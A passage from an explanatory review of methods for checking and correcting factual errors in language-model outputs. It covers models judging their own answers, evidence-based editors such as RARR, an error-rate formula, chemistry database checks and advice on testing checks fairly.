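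Human ratings of factual reliability on 50 of the summaries rose more, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That increase is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the system had changed five of the 50, those five would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, and the largest possible gain is 4.

Like this system, the judges in the grounding part of FACTS missed many unfaithful answers, even though they had the whole document.

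### Models that approve their own misreadings

A model is especially likely to miss an error that it made itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested this with questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage* (2026). Six small open models answered the questions and then judged whether their own answers were correct. When judging, they were given the image but no record of how they had reached the answer. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

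When the six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written each one, every model favoured its own errors. After allowing for each judge's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself.

When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the earlier answer prevents the model from copying the error, but the model can still make the same error again. Methods such as Chain-of-Verification, which also rely on fresh answers, may therefore miss some errors.

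Five rounds of checking, in which the models revised their answers in response to their own verdicts, lowered accuracy from 41.20% to 38.58%. The models corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Jin and colleagues propose a narrower check called MirageCheck. The model produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. It then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. On average, this lowered the share of wrong answers the models accepted to 39.5%. But the reported averages imply that the share of right answers they accepted also fell, from about 84% to about 62%. In the five-round test, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.27%, which prevented the decline but did not produce a real improvement.

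Some of these errors came from a lack of knowledge rather than misreading, since a model that doesn't know what a fracture looks like will fail however carefully it examines the image. False acceptance was also 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The experiment still suggests how to check a text. If the draft says that the company opened in 1978, asking for the opening year again may lead the model to the same wrong line. Asking what happened in 1978 could reveal that the founder's first patent dates from that year.

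### Searching for evidence and editing the draft

*RARR* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced a method that searches outside the model for evidence about the claims in a draft, checks whether the evidence agrees with them, and edits the claims that conflict with it. The edits should leave the rest of the draft unchanged. In a paragraph about the company's history, for instance, RARR might change only the year, from 1991 to 1987.

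Small edits matter because an editor can also make a draft better supported by deleting most of it. Huang's review of training-free methods includes a comparison of RARR with EFEC, an editor trained for the task. Both received the same evidence for 150 passages:

| Editor | Increase in support from the evidence | Original intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 12.9 points | 16.0% |
| RARR | 8.0 points | 90.0% |

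EFEC's edits left fewer claims unsupported than RARR's, but they usually changed what the draft was meant to convey. RARR did better when support and preservation of the draft's intended meaning were considered together.

In a more recent comparison, Xie and Ni give their own system a factuality score of 82, against 60 for RARR with web search and 67 for RARR with the original article. The uncorrected summaries scored 81, so an editor that changed nothing would have beaten RARR by almost as much. Xie and Ni also took the RARR scores from an earlier study instead of running RARR on the same 100 summaries, so their comparison doesn't establish how much better one editor is than the other, or even that RARR made the summaries worse.

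### Finding an error and repairing it

The chemistry experiment shows why a check with outside evidence can succeed on one kind of fact and do little for another. Polat and colleagues describe the result with a formula. Let *e*₀ be the share of claims that are wrong before the check. The check flags a share *d* of the wrong claims and repairs a share *r* of those it flags. It also flags a share *f* of the right claims by mistake and breaks a share *b* of those. The error rate afterwards is:

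*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*₀)*fb*

For molecular formulas, the database check caught 82% of the errors and repaired 97% of those it caught. If it made almost no right answers wrong, the equation predicts that the error rate would fall from 22% to 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. For formation energies, the check caught only 19% of the errors, so most remained even though the model usually applied the corrections it was given.

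Flagging more claims didn't help when the check couldn't supply the correct value. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a formation energy if several sampled answers disagreed. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate didn't improve. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

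A small formatting difference can also stop a check from working. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 50% of its molecular formulas wrong, and the database check corrected almost none of them because the model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

A check can fail because of the reference it uses. A simple comparison flagged 116 of the models' values for band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of these were correct experimental values that the program had compared with theoretical calculations. In a test on physical constants, an outdated reference value caused the check to introduce errors into answers that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had got right.

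The check must also cover the claim the user needs. In 52 tasks, the models had to use a chemical fact to reach a final answer, such as a compound's molar mass. Checking the chemical facts alone changed the share of correct final answers from 83% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain. When the program also calculated the final quantity and gave it to the model, the share rose to 90%.

Supplying the evidence before the model writes can work better than correcting the draft. When the prompt included the database's formation energy and an instruction to restate it, only 1.0% of answers were wrong or lacked a value, compared with 33% when the draft was checked afterwards. That test always supplied the correct record, whereas a live search found the formation energy for only 23 of 101 compounds and brought no improvement. Web search improved many answers in HalluHard, but it helps only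 if the system finds the right source.

### Choosing and testing a check

The diagnostic steps described earlier show which kinds of error a system makes. The tester can then choose a check that has the right evidence:

| Likely error | Check to run | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a line | Ask about each claim with the text but without the draft, and require a quotation | The model misreads the line again, or quotes a real sentence about something else |
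| A remembered fact replaced the text | Require a quotation and have a program search the text for it | A judge that knows the fact accepts a quotation that doesn't support it |
| The text doesn't support a claim | Look for support in the whole text and delete the claim if there is none | The model overlooks the support and deletes a good claim |
| The model misapplied a stored fact | Ask separate closed-book questions | The model repeats a misconception or drops right claims |
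| The model lacks the fact or learned it wrongly | Search the web or a database | The search finds the wrong page or an outdated value |
| The model calculated wrongly | Repeat the calculation with a program | The model gave the program the wrong numbers |

Testing the chosen check requires both drafts with known errors and drafts that are entirely correct, since faulty drafts alone can't show how much correct material the check damages or removes. A person or a separate judge should label the claims before and after revision, because a checker that also scores the result will miss the same errors both times.

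Four results matter:

1. **Errors removed.** The tester counts how many false or unfaithful claims the check corrected and how many it deleted. A correction gives the user the right fact, while a deletion leaves a gap.
2. **Right claims damaged.** This includes claims that the check made false and good claims that it removed.
3. **Abstentions.** Huang separates the share of questions a model answers from the share of those answers that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions with a wrong answer. The trained Gemma model answered 84.0% of its questions and got about 11.5% of those wrong, so 9.7% of all questions received a wrong answer.
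4. **Cost.** In the chemistry experiment, the database check needed an average of 1.75 model calls per answer, self-critique three and Chain-of-Verification four. The system built by Xie and Ni took about a minute per summary.

A check that reduces errors in a weak model's drafts can increase them in a strong model's. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors and corrects 90% of those, but also flags 10% of correct claims and makes a fifth of those wrong. By the formula above, it would lower an error rate of 20% to 7.2% but raise an error rate of 2% to about 2.5%. The tester therefore has to repeat the test after switching to a better model.

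A fair comparison also gives the alternatives the same number of responses and the same instructions. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems, using nine responses per problem, and the debates scored 83.0%. A simple vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. An earlier study had reported a large gain from self-correction on a writing task, but its review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, the models scored 81.8% without any review and 75.1% after self-correction.
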